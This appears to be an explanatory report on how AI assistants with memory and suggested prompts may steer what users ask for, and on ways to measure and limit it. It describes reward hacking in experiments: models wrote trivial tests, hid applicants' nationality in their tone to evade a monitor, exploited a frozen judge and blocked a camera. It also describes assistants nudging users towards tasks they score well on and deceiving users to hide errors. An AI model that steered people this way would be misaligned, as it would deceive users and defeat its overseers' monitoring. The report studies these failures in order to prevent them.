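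In 638 real conversations, models made 11–26% of the contributions that shaped goals. They rarely set the overall aim but often supplied details, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. People misjudge how much they contribute themselves. When ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

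Most of the indirect influence looks like ordinary collaboration. In 60% of a sample of 30 requirements that users had written, the user wanted a change to something the assistant had produced. Someone who reads a draft and asks for a shorter one has been influenced but hardly steered. A model inferred the links between the assistant's actions and users' requirements from the text. The links were over 90% accurate in manual checks, but a person reading the same transcript can't know what the user would otherwise have asked for.

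### Switching a feature off for some users

A developer can use a holdout to tell steering from help for groups of people, though not for individuals. They randomly choose some users, switch off memory or suggestions for them, and compare their later requests with everyone else's.

Facebook has run an advertising holdout since 2013, in which a random 0.5% of users are assigned at sign-up to a group that sees almost no ads (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). Because they are assigned at sign-up, nobody in the group brings habits from the ordinary version. Long experiments can also reveal effects that short ones miss. In an experiment on the music service Pandora that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads over 21 months as a one-month test would have suggested.

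Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't mixes the feature's immediate effect with any lasting change in the users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separates the two. Both groups first get the same version, to check that they behave alike. They then get different versions, typically for about three months, and finally the same version again. Any difference that remains in this last stage, called the post-period, comes from what the users experienced earlier.

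Testing an assistant also requires a post-period because suggestions can replace requests that users would otherwise type. Suppose a user would type ten requests in a week, three of them for quick fixes, and suggestions now supply two of those three. She then types eight requests, only one of them for a quick fix. The share of quick fixes in her typed requests falls from 30% to 12.5%, although she wants the same things as before. To avoid mistaking this for a change in what she wants, the developer should switch suggestions off for both groups before comparing what people type.

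Memory complicates comparisons after the experiment ends because the assistant's notes remain. If one group keeps its old notes, any difference between the groups may come from the notes rather than from a change in the users, so the developer needs to turn memory off for both groups. People used to memory may then type more background, so the developer should compare the subjects of requests rather than their length.

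Google also has a way to follow changes as they happen. Each day it gives the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally have the old one, and compares them with people who have had the new version throughout. Both groups see the same version that day and differ only in which one they used before. This would work for suggestions but not for memory, because after one day the assistant would have almost no notes about the person.

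Users who leave can distort any of these comparisons. Simionato (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, warns that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet lower a product's total value because users leave. Departures can also look like steering. If suggestions annoy people with difficult problems and they quit, the remaining users will ask for easier things on average, even though nobody has changed their mind.

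### Drift towards tasks that score well

Once a developer knows that requests have changed, the direction of the change matters. One way to measure it is to sort requests into types, find the assistant's success rate on each type, and split any change in the average score into two parts:

Change in average = Σ new share × (new score − old score) + Σ (new share − old share) × old score

The first sum measures improvement at the same tasks, and the second measures the change in what people ask for. In the shop owner's case, the nudge didn't change the assistant's success rates, so the whole rise in the expected score, from 0.55 to 0.75, comes from the second sum. A company that tracked only the average would think its assistant had improved. The scores should come from a fixed set of test tasks with an independent grader, because users' own ratings may shift along with their requests.

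Sensible users also drift towards high-scoring tasks on their own. The job seeker who stopped asking about salaries after two wrong answers raised the assistant's average score without any steering. Timing can help a developer distinguish the two cases. If people switch to easier requests before they have seen the assistant fail at a harder one, their own experience of failure can't be the reason, though they may have heard about its weaknesses from colleagues.

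### Asking people later

A developer can judge whether a changed request served the user partly by asking the user. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people in advance what they want from a system, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. An assistant's developer could ask new users what they hope to use it for. A month later, a survey could show each person a few of their own requests, chosen at random, and ask whether they would make them again.

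The survey should reach people outside their conversations with the assistant. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later told it "it wasn't me". The researchers note that others may have felt regret without saying so.

The survey also shouldn't mention influence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues never mentioned ads when they surveyed 53,166 Facebook users. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small share of the choices. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than people without them, but the median user wanted about the same amount to give it up: $31 with ads and $32 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Time spent was a poor guide to how much people valued the service, and the number of requests may also be a poor guide to whether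 people are glad they made them.

Influence can produce approval, as it may have done in the experiment with the substituted letters. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, so they saw nothing to regret. Disapproval can mislead too, because users may regret a sensible request that turned out badly. Comparing answers between randomly assigned groups is more useful, because the groups should share any general tendency to approve or regret.

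### A holdout with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to know whether prompt suggestions change what people ask its programming assistant to do. In this example, where all figures are invented, 30% of requests are for quick fixes when there are no suggestions, and the company wants to detect a shift of two percentage points.

A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is 2.8 times its standard error, the rule that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. If the company analyses one randomly chosen request per user, each group needs

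2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 0.02² ≈ 8,400 people.

It assigns 10,000 people to each group. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group in their five-day trial of personalisation, to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. For a share of 30%, an effect of that size is a shift of about 14 percentage points, so a trial with 380 people per group would probably miss a shift of two points.

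One group gets suggestions for twelve weeks and the other doesn't. Then neither group gets them for two weeks, while the company records what both groups type. This example assumes that nobody leaves.

| Type of request | Success rate on fixed test tasks | Group without suggestions | Group that had suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 90% | 30% | 34% |
| Finding the cause of a fault | 40% | 25% | 21% |
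| Everything else | 70% | 45% | 45% |

The share of quick fixes is four percentage points higher in the group that had suggestions (95% confidence interval: 2.7 to 5.3 points). The suggestions therefore influenced what people ask for, even when no suggestion is on the screen. The new mix of requests would raise the assistant's average success rate from 68.5% to 70.5%.

This doesn't yet establish steering. People may have learned from the suggestions that a quick fix is often enough. Quick fixes may also be easier to describe in one line, in which case any suggestion tool would promote them, whatever its training rewarded.

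A month later, the company asks everyone whether they would make the same request again. In the group without suggestions, 80% of those who asked for a quick fix say yes. If the figure is also 80% in the group with suggestions, the extra quick fixes are as welcome as the rest, and the suggestions look like help.

Suppose instead that it is 73%. The groups then have about 2,480 endorsed quick fixes out of 3,400 and 2,400 out of 3,000, so the 400 additional requests brought only about 80 additional endorsements. If the suggestions didn't affect the other 3,000 requests, people endorse just a fifth of the requests that the suggestions added. The survey needs a high response rate, though. If only one person in ten replied, the seven-point drop would be about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence.

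It also matters which types of request users endorse less. If endorsement fell equally for every type, the people who had just lost their suggestions might be in a worse mood. Mood is a weaker explanation if endorsement fell only for quick fixes, where the assistant scores best. That result would count towards steering, because requests would have shifted towards something the reward favours but users, on reflection, do not.

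To find out whether the model learned this from being trained on accepted suggestions, the company would need a third group that gets suggestions from the same model before that training. If the earlier version shifted requests by one point and the later version by four, the training would account for the other three.

Even this study could miss steering aimed at a few people. A shift of 40 percentage points among 2% of users would move the overall share by only 0.8 points. The company could look separately at people whose stored notes describe them as dependent on the assistant, as long as it chose that group before seeing the results.

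### Simulated users with fixed goals

A developer can run another comparison before release, using simulated users. Each user has a fixed goal that the assistant can't see, such as finding out why a shop loses orders. The same users talk to the model before and after it is trained on the feature. Because researchers know the goals, they can count every attempt to draw a user away from their goal.

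The test is more informative if the assistant's tools work in half the conversations and fail in the other half. A model that has learned to avoid failure would redirect users mainly when the tools fail. An honest adviser might do so too, but would mention the failure. Giving some other reason suggests steering, as when the trained booking assistant agreed that subtitles can be tiring.

Simulated users don't reliably keep to their goals, however. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), one simulated user was told to try for an appointment on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but after Monday failed it skipped to Friday. Rewording only the assistant's replies changed the share of tasks the simulated user completed as instructed from 62.8% to 92.8%. Training usually changes a model's wording, so a new version could seem to steer users when it has only confused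 the simulator. Developers can reduce this problem by counting the assistant's attempts to redirect users instead of the simulator's final requests.

Testing with simulated users can also make steering look rarer than it is. Language models playing users tend to reveal their whole goal in the first message, a problem that *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) addresses. Real people often start with something vague, which gives an assistant more room to shape what they ask for.

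When simulated users have fixed goals, good advice that would change a goal also looks like a fault. Some of these users should therefore have goals based on a mistake that a good assistant would correct. A model that has become a better adviser would redirect those users more often without redirecting the others.

### What would users have wanted anyway?

People's preferences change even without an assistant. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well models keep up with users' preferences, cites psychological research showing that preferences shift with experience, roles and life events. A developer who only compared what users want now with what they wanted at first would count all these changes as the assistant's influence.

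Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to allow for such changes before releasing a recommender system, a program that chooses what content to show. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences change.
2. Use it to simulate the same users with the new recommender and with one that shows random items. The second simulation stands in for natural change.
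3. Value the items that users chose under the new recommender by the preferences they would have had under the random one. If they score much worse that way, the recommender has moved people towards things they would not otherwise have wanted.

The researchers tested this on artificial users, whose real preferences they knew. These users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table shows the total value of the chosen items by three standards:

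| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first two standards correspond to goal-steering and goal-preserving evaluation, and the third adds natural change. The long-term recommender scores best of the three when judged by the users' preferences at the time, but worst when judged by the preferences they would have had if they had been shown random items. The paper measures distance from natural change as the gap between those two scores, which is 8.58 for the long-term recommender, 3.70 for the short-term one and 0.71 for the one with the penalty.

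When the researchers used preferences estimated from the records instead of the real ones, the two long-term systems ranked in the same order, but the worse one got a combined score of 8.91 on the three standards, well above its true score of 6.33. A developer could therefore use the method to compare versions, but shouldn't treat a good score as proof of safety. The method also requires a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, which nobody has for requests typed to an assistant.

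The random baseline makes little sense for an assistant, because random suggestions would mostly be useless and people would ignore them. A holdout group without suggestions better shows how people change on their own. But the effect being measured differs slightly with each baseline. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some people discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. Others read a fixed AI-written response in the same interface and could not reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Because both groups read AI-written text, this comparison isolates the effect of the exchange from any effect of reading such text.

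### What current benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks mostly score what an assistant writes, not what its users go on to ask for. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for tactics that keep users engaged and for "sneaking", in which a chatbot changes the meaning of a user's prompt while rephrasing it. A memory system could also change the meaning of a rule when rewriting it, but the benchmark examines single replies. *INTIMA* (2025), which has 368 prompts designed to bring out companion-like behaviour, also scores single replies.

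Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations of up to 12 turns with a simulated user who grew steadily more attached to them. When the user treated the model as human, expressed affection and handed over decisions all at once, six of the eight models reinforced the behaviour significantly more than in control conversations. Because the simulated user drives the escalation, the test measures whether a model resists a change in the user but can't show whether it would start one.

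*CoMPASS* also suggests caution when using judge models to compare two versions of a model. Its two judge models agreed well overall on which conversations were worse (a rank correlation of 0.80), but their scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Much of the agreement came from large differences between models. Within a single model, the average correlation was only 0.47, and a developer testing the effect of training is looking for similarly small differences.

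*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 809 measures and 48,540 simulated conversations. The ten models tested avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations designed to detect it. The researchers point out that some harms develop over many interactions, but each of their conversations lasts six turns.

Counting manipulative cues in an assistant's replies is not enough to tell how much it influences people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people discussed policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. On policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear, when its instructions called for such cues, compared with 8.8% when they only gave it a hidden goal.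 Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. Artificial dialogues also contained more cues than conversations with real people. Each participant had only one conversation, so the study doesn't cover influence that builds up over repeated conversations.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) links influence more closely to particular replies. In each task, an AI used a specified manipulative tactic at five set points, and the participant made a choice after each one. Participants also made choices after neutral replies, so that they would not associate every choice with manipulation. A developer could plant known nudges in the same way to check that a test can detect steering before trusting a result that finds none.

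Some benchmarks span many sessions, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) observes that earlier work of this kind treats repeated use as a memory problem, in which a system must remember, retrieve and adapt. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), for example, compares agents with and without memory over 20 sessions with simulated users. It measures task success, user effort and conversation length, so an agent that led its users towards easier tasks might score better. *PersistBench*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, supplies the stored memories, so it can't show what an assistant would choose to write down.

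Influence over many sessions is also harder to simulate. *CompanionSim* (2026) notes that the number of paths a conversation could take multiplies with every message, and that simulated data must be paired with studies of real interactions, which researchers can rarely obtain. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends tracking the assistant's replies, the user's behaviour and the use of personal disclosures together over time, and checking whether the assistant repeatedly hides alternatives.

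A benchmark for steering would need an assistant that writes its own notes and suggestions, and simulated users whose wishes respond to it roughly as real people's do. It would score how the users' unaided requests changed over many sessions. *HorizonBench* includes data on how real people's preferences change over time, which developers could use to set the natural rate of change. They would have to use holdouts with real users to measure how much an assistant adds to that change.

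## What could developers do to limit steering?

A developer who finds that an assistant steers its users can change its training, the product around it, or both. Changes to training remove the reward for influencing people. But a model can also nudge people because it copied the habit from human writers, and changes to the product weaken the influence whatever its cause.

### Leaving user reactions out of the reward

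The most direct remedy is for developers to stop counting accepted suggestions, extra messages and return visits as success. Training would then no longer reward a model for offering the suggestion users are most likely to click, or for ending replies with a teaser to prolong the conversation. But an assistant scored on finished tasks would still score higher when the shop owner asked for the easy warning message instead of the cause of the fault.

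Ignoring clicks would discard some information about quality, as the tests of Alibaba's system showed. A developer could instead use clicks only to decide whether to interrupt the user at all. In the earlier example of a trivial and a valuable edit, programmers accept both often enough to make either worth showing, and a separate measure of usefulness could pick the valuable one.

User reactions can also influence which model a company releases, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the company would have to limit how much weight it gives them in that decision too.

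### Rewarding an overseer's approval

Completion rewards are harder to give up, because an assistant has to learn to finish tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose limiting how far the credit for a result can travel. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". As in myopic training, each action gets credit only for its own score, but that score has two parts:

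score = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with later steps. An assistant trained on immediate reward alone would have little reason to do groundwork, such as reading a log file before anyone asks about it. Approval gives it a reason, if the overseer can see why reading the log is useful. The researchers use the test for control incentives described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later rewards or the later state, which includes the shop owner's next request.

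One of their experiments resembles an assistant that writes its own instructions. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote test cases for it, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which passes credit for the program back to the test-writing step, taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better, although both methods scored each step the same way.

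In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this.

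Both experiments had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that works with someone for months. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering reply gets a good rating immediately. The model still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions. If the overseer is the user, training rewards the model for persuading the user, so the approval should come from someone else.

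The overseer must also judge the plan and ignore its outcome. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read the summary of the application and made a decision, and the researchers based the overseer's approval on that decision. The model in training soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy decided by nationality. Developers of an assistant would make the same mistake if they approved a suggestion because a simulated user accepted it and the resulting task went well.

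Having people judge every suggestion would be slow and expensive, so a large product would need a model to do most of the judging. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests learned classifiers in place of exact approval in a small grid world and finds a trade-off between safety and capability.

In the same grid world, the original MONA paper varied how many steps of future reward the agent counts. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. With accurate approval, it did the job properly when it counted only one step. With noisier approval, it had to count more steps to do well, but when it counted too many it blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate numbers of steps produced good work without cheating. For an assistant, this suggests crediting earlier steps for later results within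 one task, but not for results that come after the user's next request.

### Ignoring reward gained through the user

A developer can also keep the later rewards but exclude any reward the assistant gains by changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of an agent's surroundings "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a user's preferences.

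To use a path-specific objective, the developer chooses a delicate variable, such as the user's next request, and a default action, such as showing no suggestion. A simulation estimates how the variable would develop after the default action. Training then scores each action by the reward it would earn if the variable developed that way. The score still includes the action's other effects.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent is heading for a melting ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the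 short path. Similarly, an assistant trained this way could adapt if the shop owner changed her mind for her own reasons. Goal-preserving evaluation can give an assistant an incentive to hold her to her first request, but this training would not.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried path-specific scoring in the simulated news service described earlier, whose readers become more interested in whatever it shows them. It slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, which moves learners between groups of users, reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it.

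Path-specific scoring didn't stop the drift either. Even a service that chose topics at random changed its readers somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Removing an incentive is enough only if the remaining side effects are harmless. The paper calls this property stability, and proving that a system has it is an open problem.

The default is also hard to estimate. Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects, so the developer has to add assumptions about how people change. A poor estimate makes the scores less accurate, but it doesn't restore the incentive to steer as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the assistant does.

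### Both methods applied to a suggestion feature

Suppose the shop owner's assistant can show one suggested prompt after a reply, or none. All the figures in this example are invented. As before, without a suggestion she asks for the warning message 30% of the time, and the assistant succeeds at 90% of those requests. She asks for the cause of the fault the other 70% of the time, and the assistant succeeds at 40% of those. If the assistant suggests the warning, she asks for it 70% of the time. If it suggests a search of the order logs, she asks for the warning 10% of the time. The assistant opens the logs to prepare that suggestion, which raises its success rate at finding the fault to 50%. An engineer who knows that the shop is losing orders acts as overseer.

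| Suggestion | Expected success at her next request | Path-specific score | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Add a warning message | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Search the order logs | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.8 |

Training on the first column would teach the model to suggest the warning. A path-specific objective changes the calculation as follows:

1. The developer treats her next request as the delicate variable and showing no suggestion as the default.
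2. A holdout group without suggestions supplies the default mix of requests, 30% and 70%.
3. The training program scores every suggestion on that mix. The warning gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, the same as no suggestion. The log search gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, because opening the logs helps with a task she would probably have requested anyway.

The gain comes entirely from the preparation. If the assistant opened the logs and suggested nothing, it would also score 0.62. Training on this objective therefore removes the reward for steering, but it can't teach the model which suggestion to write. This is a serious limitation for a feature meant to affect the next request.

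MONA fills that gap with the engineer's judgment:

1. The model proposes a suggestion.
2. The engineer scores it from the conversation and the shop's records, without seeing whether she accepts it or how the task turns out.
3. Training credits the suggestion with that score alone.
4. If she sends it, the work that follows gets its own score, and none of that credit goes back to the suggestion.

The model now learns to suggest the log search. This suggestion still influences her, raising the chance that she asks for the cause of the fault from 70% to 90%. The engineer's opinions now shape her requests, as the assistant's success rates did before. An engineer who disliked quick fixes would teach the model to discourage them for every shop owner, including one who plans to replace the whole ordering system next month. The engineer should therefore judge each suggestion by what the particular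 user wants to achieve.

Developers also need to avoid rewarding an assistant for what it writes to memory based on the user's later ratings. Suppose the assistant saves a note that a user prefers quick fixes. If training rewarded it for that note based on her ratings the next month, it would again have an incentive to steer her through the notes it saves.

### Scoring suggestions by later endorsement

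An overseer can't know every user's aims, so a developer could ask users once they have had time to think. Suppose 70% of users accept the warning suggestion and 50% accept the log search. A week later, 40% of those who accepted the warning say they would make the request again, compared with 70% for the log search. A reward based on acceptance would favour the warning. A reward based on the later answers could give 1 for a request the user would make again, −1 for one they wouldn't, and 0 for an ignored suggestion. The warning would then average 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.14 and the log search 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20, so this reward would favour the log search.

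Waiting a week for each score slows training, and many users won't answer. *RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the AI's advice before they rate it. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. A simple simulation may miss the consequences of decisions that unfold in many stages, such as those in a long relationship with an assistant.

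Farquhar and colleagues' MONA paper argues against hindsight for future superhuman systems, because scoring an AI on outcomes rewards it for arranging them. Their evidence is the loan experiment with the frozen copy. But the two methods guard against different failures. Hindsight helps when advice looks good now and turns out badly, as with many quick fixes. It fails when the advice has also changed the rater's judgment, as with the distorted beliefs in the Claude conversations. Later endorsement is therefore most useful where the user can check a result, such as whether orders still go missing.

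### Separating the model that suggests from the model that works

Rewarding an assistant for completing tasks encourages it to propose easy ones only if its proposals also affect that reward. A developer could train one model to suggest tasks, rewarding it for approval or later endorsement of its suggestions, and train another to carry out whatever the user requests. The second model would be rewarded for good work but would not choose its tasks.

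This separation can fail, as the loan experiment shows. The frozen copy that made the decisions was already separate from the model in training, but the model in training learned to exploit the copy because its score depended on the copy's decision. The rewards therefore have to be separate as well as the models. This approach requires training a second model, and a suggester that isn't rewarded for completed tasks may propose ones that the assistant can't do. The developer could give the suggester a list of the assistant's abilities without rewarding it for the assistant's success.

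Claude Code only partly separates the roles, since the model that does the work also writes the suggested prompts. The side agent behind the optional "You should know" notes has no tools and can't change what Claude does. According to Anthropic, the main agent doesn't see a note unless the user sends it. This design limits what the side agent can do directly, but it doesn't show how Anthropic rewards the model in training.

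### Controls in the product

Memory controls work on the assistant's notes before those notes start to act as instructions. The labels proposed earlier for detecting steering can also limit it if the product uses them to exclude accepted suggestions when it infers a user's tastes. In the earlier music example, this rule kept rock at about 52% of requests instead of 68%.

The product could also ask the user to confirm an inferred note before acting on it. But ChatGPT writes most of its memories without being asked, and a user who had to confirm every one would soon stop reading the requests. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, warns of the same problem with agents that ask permission for trivial actions (OpenAI, 2025). A short weekly list of the inferred notes that affect the most replies would take users less effort to review.

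Making notes expire limits how long a mistaken one can do harm, though users will sometimes have to repeat things that were still true. The expiry period should restart only when the user raises the subject unprompted, because otherwise a suggestion based on the note could lead to its renewal. ChatGPT's newest memory system revises notes as time passes, but OpenAI mentions neither a fixed expiry date nor confirmation before a note takes effect in its announcement. The system does let users specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when.

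Developers could include stopping or trying a different approach in a list of suggestions, so that leaving the assistant's plan is as easy as continuing with it. These options take up space, and some users will find them pointless. The training reward also has to be neutral between these options and the others. Rewarding engagement would train the model to make "stop here" unattractive, while rewarding accepted suggestions would train it to offer "stop here" whenever the user was about to leave anyway. The autocomplete experiments make it plausible that the choice of options matters, but they didn't test an option to stop.

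Proactive assistants also need limits on when they may contact the user and what they may start. OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, acceptable side effects such as spending, and when it must pause for approval. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user agrees to a new scope. The assistant may not exceed the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest, though it can ask for a wider one. These rules prevent work the user never agreed to, but they can cause some delay, and the assistant can still influence the user through the scope it proposes.

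Current products have several of these controls:

| Control | Where it exists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the user can read and correct | ChatGPT's memory summary | The summary can omit details |
| Suggestions the user has to send | Claude Code | The model doing the work also writes them |
| Fewer suggestions after many go unused | Claude Code | The content of the suggestions stays the same |
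| Approval before certain steps | ChatGPT's triggered tasks and dots' purchases | The user may see only one option |
| A way to switch suggestions off | Claude Code, for one person or a whole organisation | The user has to know about it |

An off switch lets users stop a feature from influencing them without giving up the assistant. It takes little work to build, though people who use it lose the feature's benefits. It works best when each feature has its own switch, so that a user who dislikes suggestions doesn't also lose memory. Developers can go further by leaving a feature off by default, as Anthropic does with "You should know", but then many people who would have liked it will never find it.

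### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In the "No other objectives" section of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, including "revenue or upsell". In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The approved reply compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough, while the forbidden reply urges the user to upgrade. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this section as including a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under this wording, OpenAI could still reward time that it considers beneficial.

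Another section, "Respect real-world ties", discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added the section in October 2025 at the root level, which users and developers can't override. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified the rules on relationships with teenagers. OpenAI's summary of the update lists no change to "No other objectives".

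The Model Spec also ranks messages by authority, and it gives the assistant's own messages none. But when a user sends a suggested prompt, words that the model wrote become an instruction with the user's authority. That is reasonable if the user has read and endorsed them, and less so if the user pressed Tab out of habit. The application already sets the role of each message, so it could also mark accepted suggestions, and the model could then check before treating one as a firm decision.

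In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and to avoid encouraging excessive reliance. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* ranks helpfulness below good values and honesty when they conflict. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

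These are statements of policy, and neither company has published the full reward it uses in training. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but that doesn't show how much weight the passages on reliance get relative to other signals. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, because training can lag behind it, teach something that conflicts with it, or produce unintended behaviour in new situations. OpenAI also says the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes memory. A model could therefore follow every rule in its replies while the software around it chose notes or suggestions to increase engagement.

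OpenAI measures how well its models comply with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations covering every section of the Spec that concerns text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the replies, using rubrics that researchers had checked. The tests cover simple, everyday situations; longer conversations and tool use were planned but not yet included. The results are evidence that newer models follow the Spec more often within a single short exchange, but the tests can't detect a change in what a user asks for over several weeks.

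### Laws on companion chatbots and manipulation

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or a business's own operations. The law therefore usually won't cover a programming assistant, but it may cover a general assistant with a memory and a friendly manner.

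Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, they must by default remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and encourage them to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators must start reporting annually to the state in July 2027.

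None of these duties concerns which behavior developers reward in training. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more engagement or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but lawmakers removed that provision. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots that would have addressed engagement more directly.

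New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The law uses memory and unprompted questions to define a companion, but it doesn't restrict either of them.

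The European Union's AI Act addresses steering more directly. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

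A company can't escape the ban simply by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour, because the ban also covers systems that have that effect. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But most steering doesn't cause enough harm to fall under the ban. Talking someone out of a film festival to hide a booking error is deceptive, but the person loses only an evening out. Persuading a transplant patient to skip a dose is much more likely to meet the threshold. To show that the ban's other conditions are met, regulators would need evidence of what people would have decided otherwise, which requires the kind of comparison that a holdout provides.

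The Commission also consulted the public in 2025 on a planned Digital Fairness Act, meant to address addictive design and misleading interfaces more broadly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from user engagement. Their answers could provide evidence about incentives that company policies leave out.

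### Do these limits make assistants less useful?

Some of these measures make a system perform less well. The agent that won't push a person into the river earns 1 point instead of 10. An overseer who has to understand a plan before approving it will also reject some good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo made in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would probably not have taught it. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on current systems and recommended more monitoring first. ChatGPT had not yet begun to write notes from past chats in the background or to send people unrequested daily updates.

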